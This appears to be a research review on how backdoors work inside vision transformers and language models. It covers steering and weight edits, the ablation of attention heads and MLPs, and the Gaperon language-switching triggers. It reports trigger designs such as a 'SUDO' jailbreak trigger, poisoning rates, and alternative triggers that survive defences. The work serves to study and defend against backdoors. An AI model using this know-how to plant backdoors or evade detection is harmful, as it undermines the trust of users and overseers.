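On clean images $t = 0$. One image has $s = 1$, and inserting the trigger gives $t = 0.5$. Another has $s = 2$, and the trigger gives $t = 1.5$. The clean activations are $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$, and the triggered ones are $(3.5, 3)$ and $(8.5, 8)$. The differences are $(1.5, 2)$ and $(4.5, 6)$, so $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, which makes $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $\hat r^\top W = (2, 5)$ and

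$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 3\\ 1.6 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0\\ -0.6 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column is now zero, so $t$ no longer affects the component's output. It writes $(0.8, -0.6)$ for the first image and $(1.6, -1.2)$ for the second, with or without the trigger.

Steering is cruder because it subtracts the same vector $r$ from every image's activations, however strongly the trigger registered. Applied to the triggered activations, it gives $(0.5, -1)$ where the clean value was $(2, 1)$, and $(5.5, 4)$ where it was $(4, 2)$. This fixed subtraction is probably one reason the edit worked better. But the edit also alters clean vectors, removing whatever they had along $\hat r$.

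The table gives the averages for the 33 models.

| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 64.7% |

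Recovered accuracy stays below clean accuracy at least partly because the trigger itself distorts the image. The high ASR that remains on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from the Blended trigger. In the model with 5% poisoning, the edit lowered that trigger's ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%, while every other attack fell below 5%. Karayalçin and colleagues don't explain the exception. This trigger covers the whole image, so different patches might carry it along different directions, but the edit did remove the same trigger on CIFAR-10.

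The small loss of clean accuracy could also hide serious damage to the target class. That class is only one of 100, so a model could lose it entirely and still score well. The appendix lists recall, apparently for the target class, which is the share of its genuine images that the model still recognises. For CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, the edit lowered recall from 73% to 38% in the BPP model and from 90% to zero in the TrojanNN model. If these figures are for the target class, the direction partly represents that class as well as the trigger, and removing it can work by preventing the model from choosing that class.

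Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found a similar overlap in language models. In one test on Google's Gemma, simply removing the backdoor direction raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because it overlapped with the refusal directions. They therefore designed an edit that preserves four refusal directions. It reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Alibaba's Qwen. Like Karayalçin and colleagues, they assumed the trigger was known.

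*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested whether removing other directions would work just as well, using six attacks on models that answer questions about images. Removing the directions it had identified as hijacked reduced the attack success rate to 0% for all six. Removing the same number of directions at random from the same set of candidates left the rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the choice of direction mattered in these tests.

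Not every backdoor depends on a single direction, however. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a backdoor in a language model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The signal depended on how several of these vectors related to one another, and projecting out one direction failed to stop it. Refusal is also less simple than it first appeared. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed.

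### How deep the trigger travels before it reaches the summary token

Because $r^l$ exists for every layer, Karayalçin and colleagues could also steer one layer at a time to trace the trigger's effect through the model. In early layers, steering the summary token generally did nothing, which suggests that the trigger's signal hadn't yet reached that token. The share of clean images classified as the target class then rose sharply within two or three layers.

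The rise came earlier for the subtle triggers than for the static ones. For SSBA, it started at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets. Each attack's curves looked similar across datasets and poisoning rates, so the type of trigger seems to matter more than the images it is applied to.

Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network has to detect each trigger. A warp or a loss of colour levels leaves a similar trace in every patch, so the same detector can work on each token separately and attention can collect the results early. In the Blended trigger, Hello Kitty's ear looks nothing like her bow, so the network needs different detectors in different places and has to combine their results. Detecting a corner patch also depends on position. This is an interpretation of the steering curves, as they did not locate the detectors.

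*DetectViT* (2026) found that a prominent local trigger draws the attention of all heads to one small region, whereas other triggers draw the attention of some heads fully and others only partly. This supports the idea that vision transformers process these two kinds of trigger differently. *PASTA* (2026) found that a patch trigger still works in a neighbouring position, so detection can't depend strictly on one position.

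Steering all the tokens, by contrast, worked from the earliest layers for static triggers, but this reveals little about whether the network had already recognised them. A vision transformer first turns pixels into vectors by a linear map, so if the trigger is the same on every image, adding the average difference at that point is close to pasting the trigger onto the image. With WaNet and BPP, the changes vary between images and partly cancel in the average. All-token steering therefore reached its full effect only in later layers, once the network had presumably turned these changes into a common signal.

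The pattern also held in two other designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, which the researchers backdoored themselves on Tiny ImageNet. Steering the summary token worked only in the last few layers for BadNet, but from roughly the middle layers onward for WaNet. Swin-S has no summary token, so they used the average over all tokens instead.

### Do adversarial examples use the same direction?

An adversarial example is an image with tiny pixel changes, calculated to make a network misclassify it. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found that these changes often make a backdoored network predict the attacker's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues checked whether the changes act along the backdoor direction by measuring the cosine similarity between $r^l$ and the change in the summary token.

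The results depended on the trigger. For CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the BPP model assigned 1,327 of 3,200 adversarial examples to the target class, while the Blended model assigned only seven. In layer 7 of the BPP model, the average similarity was 0.84 for images that reached the target class and 0.21 for the rest. The figures were 0.72 and −0.18 for WaNet, but both were 0.08 for BadNet. This is probably because tiny changes to an image can imitate a subtle trigger but not a visible patch.

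They also started from triggered images, and between about a fifth and a half of these returned to their original class, depending on the attack. In the later layers, the changes pointed against the backdoor direction, often with a similarity below −0.5, even for images that ended up in a third class. This may explain an earlier finding that triggered images take more steps to attack, since the attack first has to undo the trigger's effect.

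### Searching the weights without data

The main limit of this work is that it requires triggered images, because the direction is computed from a known trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues present the edit as a research tool, not a defence. To use it, a defender would first have to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse attempts to do.

They also tried a detection score that needs only the weights. Each class $i$ has a row $c_i$ in the final matrix, and the model's score for the class depends on how far the summary token points along that row. If $W_l$ is an output matrix in an early layer, $c_i^\top W_l$ measures how strongly each of its inputs pushes directly towards class $i$. A backdoor is a shortcut, so it may leave unusually strong links between early layers and one class. The score adds up the links whose strength exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in the first $n$ layers:

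$$s_i = \sum_{l \le n}\sum_j \big|c_i^\top W_l\big|_j \;\mathbb{1}\Big[\big|c_i^\top W_l\big|_j > \tau\Big], \qquad Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{std},\, \tau)} .$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and std is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. The method flags a model when $Z$ is above 3 and treats the class with the highest score as the suspected target. For example, a highest score of 14, a second-highest score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 give a $Z$ of 5.

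The score detected WaNet and BPP easily, was often borderline for SSBA, and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This fits the layer-by-layer results, because subtle triggers reach the summary token early and a score based on early layers is most likely to catch them. The score also complements defences that look for odd attention patterns, which work mainly on patches. The test takes about a minute per model. However, its success varies with $n$ and $\tau$, which a defender would have to choose without knowing the attack, and an attacker who controls training could probably evade it.

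### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that poisoned training creates a region of activations that leads to the target class, and that the original trigger is only one way to reach it. If so, a defender who knows the original trigger and blocks it may still leave the region reachable by other triggers.

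They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, with four attacks on the same three datasets. They computed a mean-difference direction in a late layer, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch, moving clean activations along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for what they call alternative triggers, which are small pixel changes that both produce the target label and move the activations along the direction.

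Next they applied two defences to backdoored ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, to suppress those that favour the target class. NAD fine-tunes the network to match the internal attention maps of a clean one. The table gives the success rates of the original and alternative triggers afterwards.

| Attack | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
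|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

With ten classes, chance is 10%, so by the usual measure both defences had nearly always worked. Similarly, after fine-tuning on images with the original trigger and correct labels, that trigger mostly stopped working, but alternative triggers often still succeeded. Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers was no better. On CIFAR-10, their success rate stayed above 95% for every attack except Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image.

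It is less clear whether these inputs use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute each alternative trigger for a single image, which makes it an adversarial example, and clean networks are vulnerable to those too. An ordinary attack that aimed for the target label and ignored the direction succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four CIFAR-10 backdoors. The alternative triggers follow the direction more closely, but the search optimizes for this. A comparison with clean networks would help, but Abad and colleagues report none for their attack.

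Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested a related attack, which slightly alters the original trigger, on both defended and clean networks. It succeeded on average 79.3% of the time on defended networks and 61.7% on clean ones. Much of the attack's success therefore doesn't depend on a backdoor, but the gap suggests that part of the backdoor survives the defences. Zhu and colleagues also found that the neurons most involved in the backdoor still behaved much as they had before the defence.

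Weight orthogonalisation might do better than these defences, because it removes the direction instead of retraining the network's response to one trigger. But Karayalçin and colleagues tested it only with the original triggers, and Abad and colleagues did not test it. It is still unknown whether alternative triggers would work on an edited vision transformer.

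## Fine-tuned language models: tracing a backdoor to MLPs or attention heads

A direction in the activations describes the signal a trigger produces but doesn't identify the components that write it. In a language model, these could be attention heads or MLPs, since both write to the residual stream. Two studies reached different answers. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, traced backdoors in small models mainly to early-layer MLPs. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, traced backdoors in much larger chat models to a few dozen attention heads.

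### Early MLPs in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel used GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI language models. They trained toy versions with three layers and 338,000 weights and fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million weights.

The toy models learned an artificial language with no grammar, only lists of words that are all positive, all negative or, in one version, all neutral. In 3% of the examples used to plant the backdoor, a positive trigger word such as "love" switches the list from positive to negative words. To measure the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel gave each model a positive word followed by the trigger and measured what share of its ten highest-scoring next words were negative. The share averaged 35% in the model with two sentiments and 23% in the model with three.

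They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Replacing any of the three MLPs reduced the share of negative words to zero. Replacing the attention block in layer 2 raised the share to 44% in one model and 63% in the other. Replacing the attention block in layer 3 lowered it to 8% in one model and raised it to 50% in the other. Replacing the first attention block also reduced the share to zero, but it made the output incoherent, so that result is weak evidence about the backdoor.

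The logit lens also pointed to the MLPs. In the three-sentiment model, the first MLP's output at the trigger word favoured only negative words, and the third MLP's output favoured them 75% of the time. The second MLP's output favoured only positive words, even though the backdoor failed without it. Activation patching didn't narrow down the backdoor's location, because patching any block removed nearly all the negative words.

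In GPT-2 Medium, a three-word phrase such as "albert and james", inserted into a paragraph from a book, was meant to trigger toxic text. Lamparth and Reuel defined the ASR as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's output. The ASR was only 0.29, so the backdoor was weak. The table gives the ASR after replacing one block with its average.

| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
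|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Layer 1 is again uninformative because replacing its blocks made the text incoherent. Among the other layers, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 matter most, and replacing blocks after layer 8 had no significant effect. No single MLP accounts for the whole backdoor, and replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together still left an ASR of 0.12.

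Lamparth and Reuel also tried freezing parts of the model while they planted the backdoor. Freezing a single MLP lowered the ASR to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether the MLP was in layer 2 or in layer 13, 16 or 22, although ablating the three later layers had done almost nothing to the original backdoor. Freezing changes what training can learn, so it reveals little about where an unconstrained backdoor ends up. In the toy models, training with every MLP frozen could still produce a weak backdoor, but it took 50% longer and the share of negative words was 60% lower.

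### Replacing an MLP with one or two directions

If an MLP really produces the backdoor, a simple substitute that imitates its effect should restore the behaviour. Lamparth and Reuel built such substitutes with a method they call principal component projection (PCP) ablation. They collect the MLP's outputs on a set of inputs that includes the trigger and find the directions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ along which these outputs vary most. They then replace the whole MLP with

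$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i ,$$

where $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP and $r$ is the number of directions kept. The substitute measures how far $h$ points along each direction and writes that amount back along the same direction, multiplied by a factor $\sigma_i$. These factors are the only numbers left to tune.

Suppose there is one direction, which points towards negative words, and $\sigma = 10$. The substitute moves an ordinary positive word with $a \cdot h = -1$ by $-10$, further towards positive words. If the trigger word has $a \cdot h = 0.2$, the substitute moves it by 2 towards negative words. In this example, the substitute only amplifies a difference already present in its input. Lamparth and Reuel found that the trigger's vectors formed their own cluster after the first layer, and they concluded that changes to the trigger word's embedding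 (its starting vector) are an important part of the backdoor.

One direction was enough in the two-sentiment toy model, and two were enough in the three-sentiment model. The substitutes matched the original share of negative words almost exactly, both on triggered inputs and on the other word combinations. The factors were chosen to produce this match, but the result is still informative because one or two numbers could fit five or more kinds of input. In the two-sentiment model, multiplying the factor by 0.6 turned the backdoor off, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised the share of negative words from 35% to 42%. Replacing the second attention block with a PCP substitute served as a control, and changing that substitute's factors had only a small effect.

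Replacing the first MLP damaged the toy models' general predictions, but replacing the third did not. The method also worked less well in GPT-2 Medium. With the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 replaced by two-direction substitutes, the ASR rose from 0.12 to 0.19, still well below the original 0.29. Inserting the same kind of substitutes into a clean GPT-2 Medium produced an ASR of only 0.03, and also altering the trigger words' embeddings raised it to 0.06. The evidence that a few directions in early MLPs can run a backdoor is therefore good for the toy models but weak for GPT-2 Medium.

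### Finding backdoor heads in larger chat models

Yu and colleagues studied two chat models with about seven billion weights, Llama-2-7B-chat from Meta and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba. They planted three backdoors in each:

- **News label:** lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a sports article make the model label it as world news.
- **Fixed refusal:** "Current year: 2024" at the start of a harmless request makes the model refuse.
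- **Jailbreak:** the word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes the model comply.

They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each matrix, and applied it to both the attention and the MLP matrices.

Yu and colleagues first trained probes on the residual stream of the last prompt token. Two kinds of small non-linear classifier could tell triggered prompts from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. From about layer 17 onward, a probe trained at one layer also worked well at the others, which suggests that the signal settles into a stable form. This shows only that the trigger is decodable, and they don't report running the same probes on a clean model.

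They then ranked the attention heads by their effect on the output. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so one can swap a single head's contribution without changing the others.

1. **Averaging.** For head $h$ in layer $l$, compute its average output $\bar a_{l,h}$ at the last token of triggered prompts.
2. **Substitution.** Run the model on a clean prompt $x$, replace the head's output with $\bar a_{l,h}$, and measure how much more likely the attacker's output $y_t$ becomes:

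$$E_{l,h} = P\big(y_t \mid x,\ \text{do}(a_{l,h} \leftarrow \bar a_{l,h})\big)^{1/n} - P(y_t \mid x)^{1/n} .$$

3. **Ablation.** Set the outputs of the heads with the highest average $E_{l,h}$ to zero on triggered prompts and measure the ASR.

The exponent $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in $y_t$, makes outputs of different lengths comparable. If an output's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole output has a probability of 0.36, and the score uses its square root, 0.6. Scoring a known output this way takes one run of the model, while measuring the ASR requires generating the answer token by token.

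Most heads had almost no effect in the substitution step, but a few had a noticeably larger effect. The table gives the ASR after ablating the highest-scoring heads. The 32 heads in the last column are about 3% of the model's heads.

| Model | Backdoor | No ablation | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | News label | 100% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
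| Llama | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 60.9% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen | News label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 75.0% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Ablating about 3% of the attention heads cut the backdoor's success rate by over 90% in two of the six cases, both in Llama. Yu and colleagues use that figure to summarise all six, but in Qwen the jailbreak and fixed-refusal backdoors still worked more than half the time after ablation.

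For the fixed refusal in Llama, substituting the output of one head in layer 30 raised the refusal's per-token probability by about 20 percentage points, yet ablating the 16 top-ranked heads hardly changed the attack success rate. Other heads or the MLPs could evidently produce the refusal without them.

The jailbreak result in Llama is more convincing than the news result. A jailbreak counts as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase, so a model that produced only gibberish after ablation would still have a high ASR. An ASR of 3.5% therefore means that the model went back to refusing. In the news test, a model too damaged to give a sensible label would look like a model without a backdoor. Clean accuracy after the ablation would distinguish the two, but Yu and colleagues report only the ASR.

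### A vector built from the heads

Yu and colleagues next added up the average outputs of the top 32 heads to form a "backdoor vector",

$$V_b = \sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\text{top 32}} \bar a_{l,h} .$$

The researchers added the vector to the last token's residual stream at a single layer on clean prompts, and subtracted it there on triggered prompts. The table shows the result at the most effective layer. On clean prompts without the vector, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero in every case.

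| Model | Backdoor | Clean prompt, vector added | Triggered prompt | Triggered prompt, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | News label | 48.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 66.0% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 85.2% | 75.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen | News label | 100% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 48.1% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Qwen | Jailbreak | 26.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% |

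Changing one hidden state could thus bring the ASR close to zero in four of the six cases, and to 100% in one. By contrast, adding vectors built from randomly chosen heads never raised the ASR above 7%, and subtracting them lowered it by at most about ten points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vector works less well in Qwen because groups of its heads share some weights.

They compare the backdoor to a switch. The vector $V_b$ controls the output, but it doesn't isolate the trigger's signal. Karayalçin and colleagues computed their direction in vision transformers as the difference between triggered and clean activations. $V_b$ is not a difference of this kind, so it also contains whatever those heads normally output for a news article or a request.

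The vector also combines heads from different depths. Adding it worked best in layers 3 and 5, but for the fixed refusal in Llama it presumably includes the strong head in layer 30. In an ordinary triggered run, that head's output can't reach layer 5, which comes earlier. Adding the vector is therefore enough to produce the attacker's output, but it may work through a different mechanism from the trigger.

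### What the attention weights look like under a trigger

Older evidence suggests that attention heads should matter, because triggers change where heads attend. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined backdoored versions of BERT, a language model often fine-tuned to classify text. They looked for heads in which most tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token, such as "brilliant" in a film review or a separator like a full stop. When they inserted the trigger, many of these heads shifted their focus to the trigger word.

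Across four sets of reviews, between 80% and 93% of backdoored models had at least one attention head whose focus moved from a separator token to the trigger, compared with at most 1% of clean models. Lyu and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It classified 94% to 97% of models correctly.

Removing all the heads whose focus had moved raised accuracy on triggered reviews by only 22 to 32 percentage points, from almost zero, so most still got the wrong label. These heads contribute to the backdoor, especially those in the last three layers, but the wrong label mostly doesn't depend on them.

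The pattern also depends on the trigger. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a trigger spread over a whole sentence gives heads no single token to focus on. They instead measured how similarly different heads attend to the prompt, using the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of pairs of heads in Llama 2 models with three kinds of backdoor. On clean prompts, the cutoff for the most similar 1% of pairs was between 0.89 and 0.93, depending on the attack. On triggered prompts, it rose to between 0.97 and 0.995. Jin and colleagues think this happens because the trigger alone determines the answer, so many heads attend to the same cue instead of the rest of the prompt.

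To test whether such heads matter, they retrained them to attend more like the heads they considered safe, then fine-tuned the model on a few clean examples. For classifiers based on Llama 2, this reduced the attack success rate from 76–89% to 18–30%. Fine-tuning alone reduced it only to 39–68%, so much of the improvement came from changing the attention patterns. Part of the backdoor survived, as it did in BERT.

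Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, asked backdoored models, mainly Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, to explain their own answers. The explanations were coherent for clean film reviews but often absurd for triggered ones. One explanation for labelling a bleak review positive was that the trigger, "##", was a positive word. About 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the reason.

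Ge and colleagues also used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. The model strongly favoured its final label only in the last few layers on triggered reviews, but earlier on clean ones. When it was generating explanations for triggered reviews, the heads in the last layer attended less to the review and more to the words just generated. Both findings are correlations, and the shift in attention may result from the wrong label rather than being part of the backdoor, because any model generating a justification for a label the review doesn't support might rely less on the review.

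### Do the two findings conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways. The chat models are about 20 times larger than GPT-2 Medium, and Yu and colleagues used LoRA, poisoned more of the data and obtained much stronger backdoors. Lamparth and Reuel say that their results would need to be tested on larger models and better attacks.

A backdoor's location may even depend on the history of a single model. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), adding new backdoors to a model that already had one moved the layer most important to the backdoor from 18 to 4. The number of heads involved varies too. In the same study, making a single head in a critical layer attend to all tokens equally cut the ASR by 38% to 60%, much more than most of the single-head ablations by Yu and colleagues did.

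The two studies' methods also couldn't have found the same things. Yu and colleagues scored only heads, although their fine-tuning also changed the MLPs, so their results can't show that heads matter more than MLPs. Lamparth and Reuel compared the two, but they ablated attention one layer at a time. If a backdoor uses 16 or 32 heads across many layers, ablating one layer's attention would remove only a few of them, and the test could easily miss their combined importance. Neurons can also be effective targets. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning neurons reduced the average ASR of four attacks on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 from 56.5% to 7.3%.

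The position of the trigger probably explains more of the disagreement. In the toy GPT-2 tests, the trigger is the last word of the input, where the model also predicts the next word. No attention head has to move the signal to another position, so it is unsurprising that the MLPs appear to produce nearly all of the backdoor's effect. In the chat models, the trigger comes before the end of the prompt, and Yu and colleagues measured each head's output only at the last token. This method is well suited to finding heads that bring the trigger's signal to the place where the answer starts, but it would miss an MLP that detects "SUDO" at the word's own position.

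A head can also carry a backdoor without having changed. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that attention heads are necessary for the backdoor in their toy models but can stay as they were in the clean model. An experiment in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) suggests how this is possible. Its researchers trained one fixed vector $v$ and added it to the last token of every prompt. Although the vector never varied, the model's behaviour still depended on whether a trigger appeared in the prompt. Their explanation is that the vector changes what the heads look for. If $x$ is the last token's vector and $k_j$ is the key of an earlier token $j$ (its vector multiplied by $W_K$), the head's attention score for that token becomes

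$$(x + v)W_Q \cdot k_j = xW_Q \cdot k_j + vW_Q \cdot k_j ,$$

leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$. The extra term is large only for tokens whose keys point in the direction of $vW_Q$. Suppose $vW_Q = (4, 0)$, ordinary tokens have the key $(0, 1)$ and the trigger has the key $(1, 0)$. The scores of ordinary tokens don't change, while the trigger's score rises by 4, which multiplies its attention weight relative to theirs by about 55. On a prompt without the trigger, the vector makes no difference to this head. An altered MLP or embedding could have the same effect, in which case an ablation would point to the head even though the training had changed something else.

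The two findings are therefore compatible if early MLPs help detect the trigger and attention heads then carry the result to the position where the model produces its answer. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives some support to this division. It used activation patching on the Gaperon language models and found that the trigger's representation forms in early layers and that the heads it activates overlap with those for ordinary language. But neither Lamparth and Reuel nor Yu and colleagues tested both steps on the same backdoor. A direct test would ablate the MLPs at the trigger's position and the heads at the last position, separately and together, in one model.

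Such a division may not hold for every kind of language model, either. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* studied a GPT-2 model that reasons in continuous vectors and found that ablating any single attention head lowered the attack success rate by at most three percentage points.

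## Gaperon: three studies of the same language-switching backdoors

The results for GPT-2 and for the larger chat models are hard to compare because each team planted its own backdoors in its own models. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute for computer science, have since studied one pair of backdoors in three ways. The backdoors are in the Gaperon language models, which Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) trained from scratch on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of English, French and code. The models have 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights (1.5B, 8B and 24B).

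Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. In one poisoned training text, an English sentence about data analysis software breaks off after "large volumes", the trigger follows, and the sentence continues in French with "de données" ("of data").

Godey and colleagues scattered 25,600 such texts per language through the training data, and each model trained on each text once. Trigger tokens made up at most 0.00005% of the data. Even so, on 1,000 new English texts, the French trigger switched the language 91.2% of the time in the 1.5B model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger worked almost as often, at 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%.

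### Why researchers want a harmless backdoor

The triggers are public, so researchers can compare triggered prompts with closely matched controls. They can also score the result automatically, with a program that identifies languages or by comparing the model's logits for French and English words.

A harmful backdoor would be much harder to measure during pretraining. Souly and colleagues, who used a similar switch from English to German, explain that researchers can evaluate a harmful backdoor only after safety training. Before that, a model may produce harmful text with or without the trigger, whereas a change of language is easy to detect at any point in pretraining.

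Not every public model with a planted language switch is suitable for this kind of study. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of models trained on data that included a trigger for German replies, but in only 50 poisoned conversations, each included twice. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the released Apertus models and found that the trigger did not work reliably. They think the small number of examples is a plausible reason.

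### Comparing trigger heads with language heads

In *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to test whether the triggers rely on separate attention heads or on heads the model already uses to represent a language.

One patching run starts with an English passage that breaks off in mid-sentence. The researchers add a fake trigger with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They record the probability of $y$, the first token of the passage's French continuation. This probability is normally low because a fake trigger doesn't switch the language. They then rerun the prompt, replacing one attention head's output with its average output over all prompts with the real trigger, much as Yu and colleagues did. The head's score is the change in the log probability of $y$. If the patch raises the probability of $y$ from 0.1%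 to 1%, the score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Using a fake trigger instead of no trigger controls for the model's response to any odd string of that length.

To find the heads that normally represent the output language, Lasnier and colleagues repeated the procedure without triggers. They patched each head's average output on French passages into runs on English passages and measured how much more likely a French continuation became. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish.

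They then compared the ten highest-scoring heads for each trigger with the ten for its language, using the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 0 if two sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Across the three models, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the two sets of ten had between three and six heads in common. In 8B, they had five or six. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would have only 0.1 heads in common on average. These figures come from the revised paper, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*; the first version gave 0.66 as the top of the range.

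The language heads don't appear to be a by-product of the poisoning. In the 8B model, any two of the four languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads, even though Italian and Spanish have no triggers.

A shared head could still respond differently to a trigger and to ordinary French, so Lasnier and colleagues examined the most heavily shared head in each model. Within one language, the head's average outputs with the trigger and on ordinary text had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1.5B model, where it was 0.13. Between languages, the similarity was closer to zero.

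Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. So for the French trigger in the larger models, there is good evidence that the shared heads carry information about the trigger, but not that the backdoor needs them.

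The researchers also patched whole layers, one token of the trigger at a time, to see where the models recognise the triggers. The signal was fully formed at the trigger's last token after 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. In the 24B model this took only the first four to seven layers, so recognition may happen in the first few layers however deep the model is. The exception was the German trigger in the 1.5B model, where the signal first formed at the end of the trigger's first word and moved to the last token only around layer 12.

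### Three phases in the 8B model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tried to connect these pieces by tracing the French trigger through the 8B model from beginning to end. They left out the German trigger because its results were too noisy, probably due to how little German the training data contained.

Their prompts end with the trigger, so the trigger's last token is also the position where the model predicts the next word. They measured $D$, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. They ran each prompt normally and then with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. Finally, they restored one activation at a time in the noisy run and calculated

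$$\text{Recovery} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}}.$$

$D$ was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and $-0.9$ with noise, so a patch that raises $D$ to 2.3 has a recovery of 50%.

In layers 3 to 7 (of 32, counting from 0), attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the vector at the last token. Restoring that vector recovered only 1% of the effect at layer 3, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. Many heads contribute to this process. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

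The order of the tokens within each trigger word matters much more than the order of the words. Five of the six word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French. They suggest that the heads first build each word from its tokens and then add the three results, because a sum doesn't depend on order.

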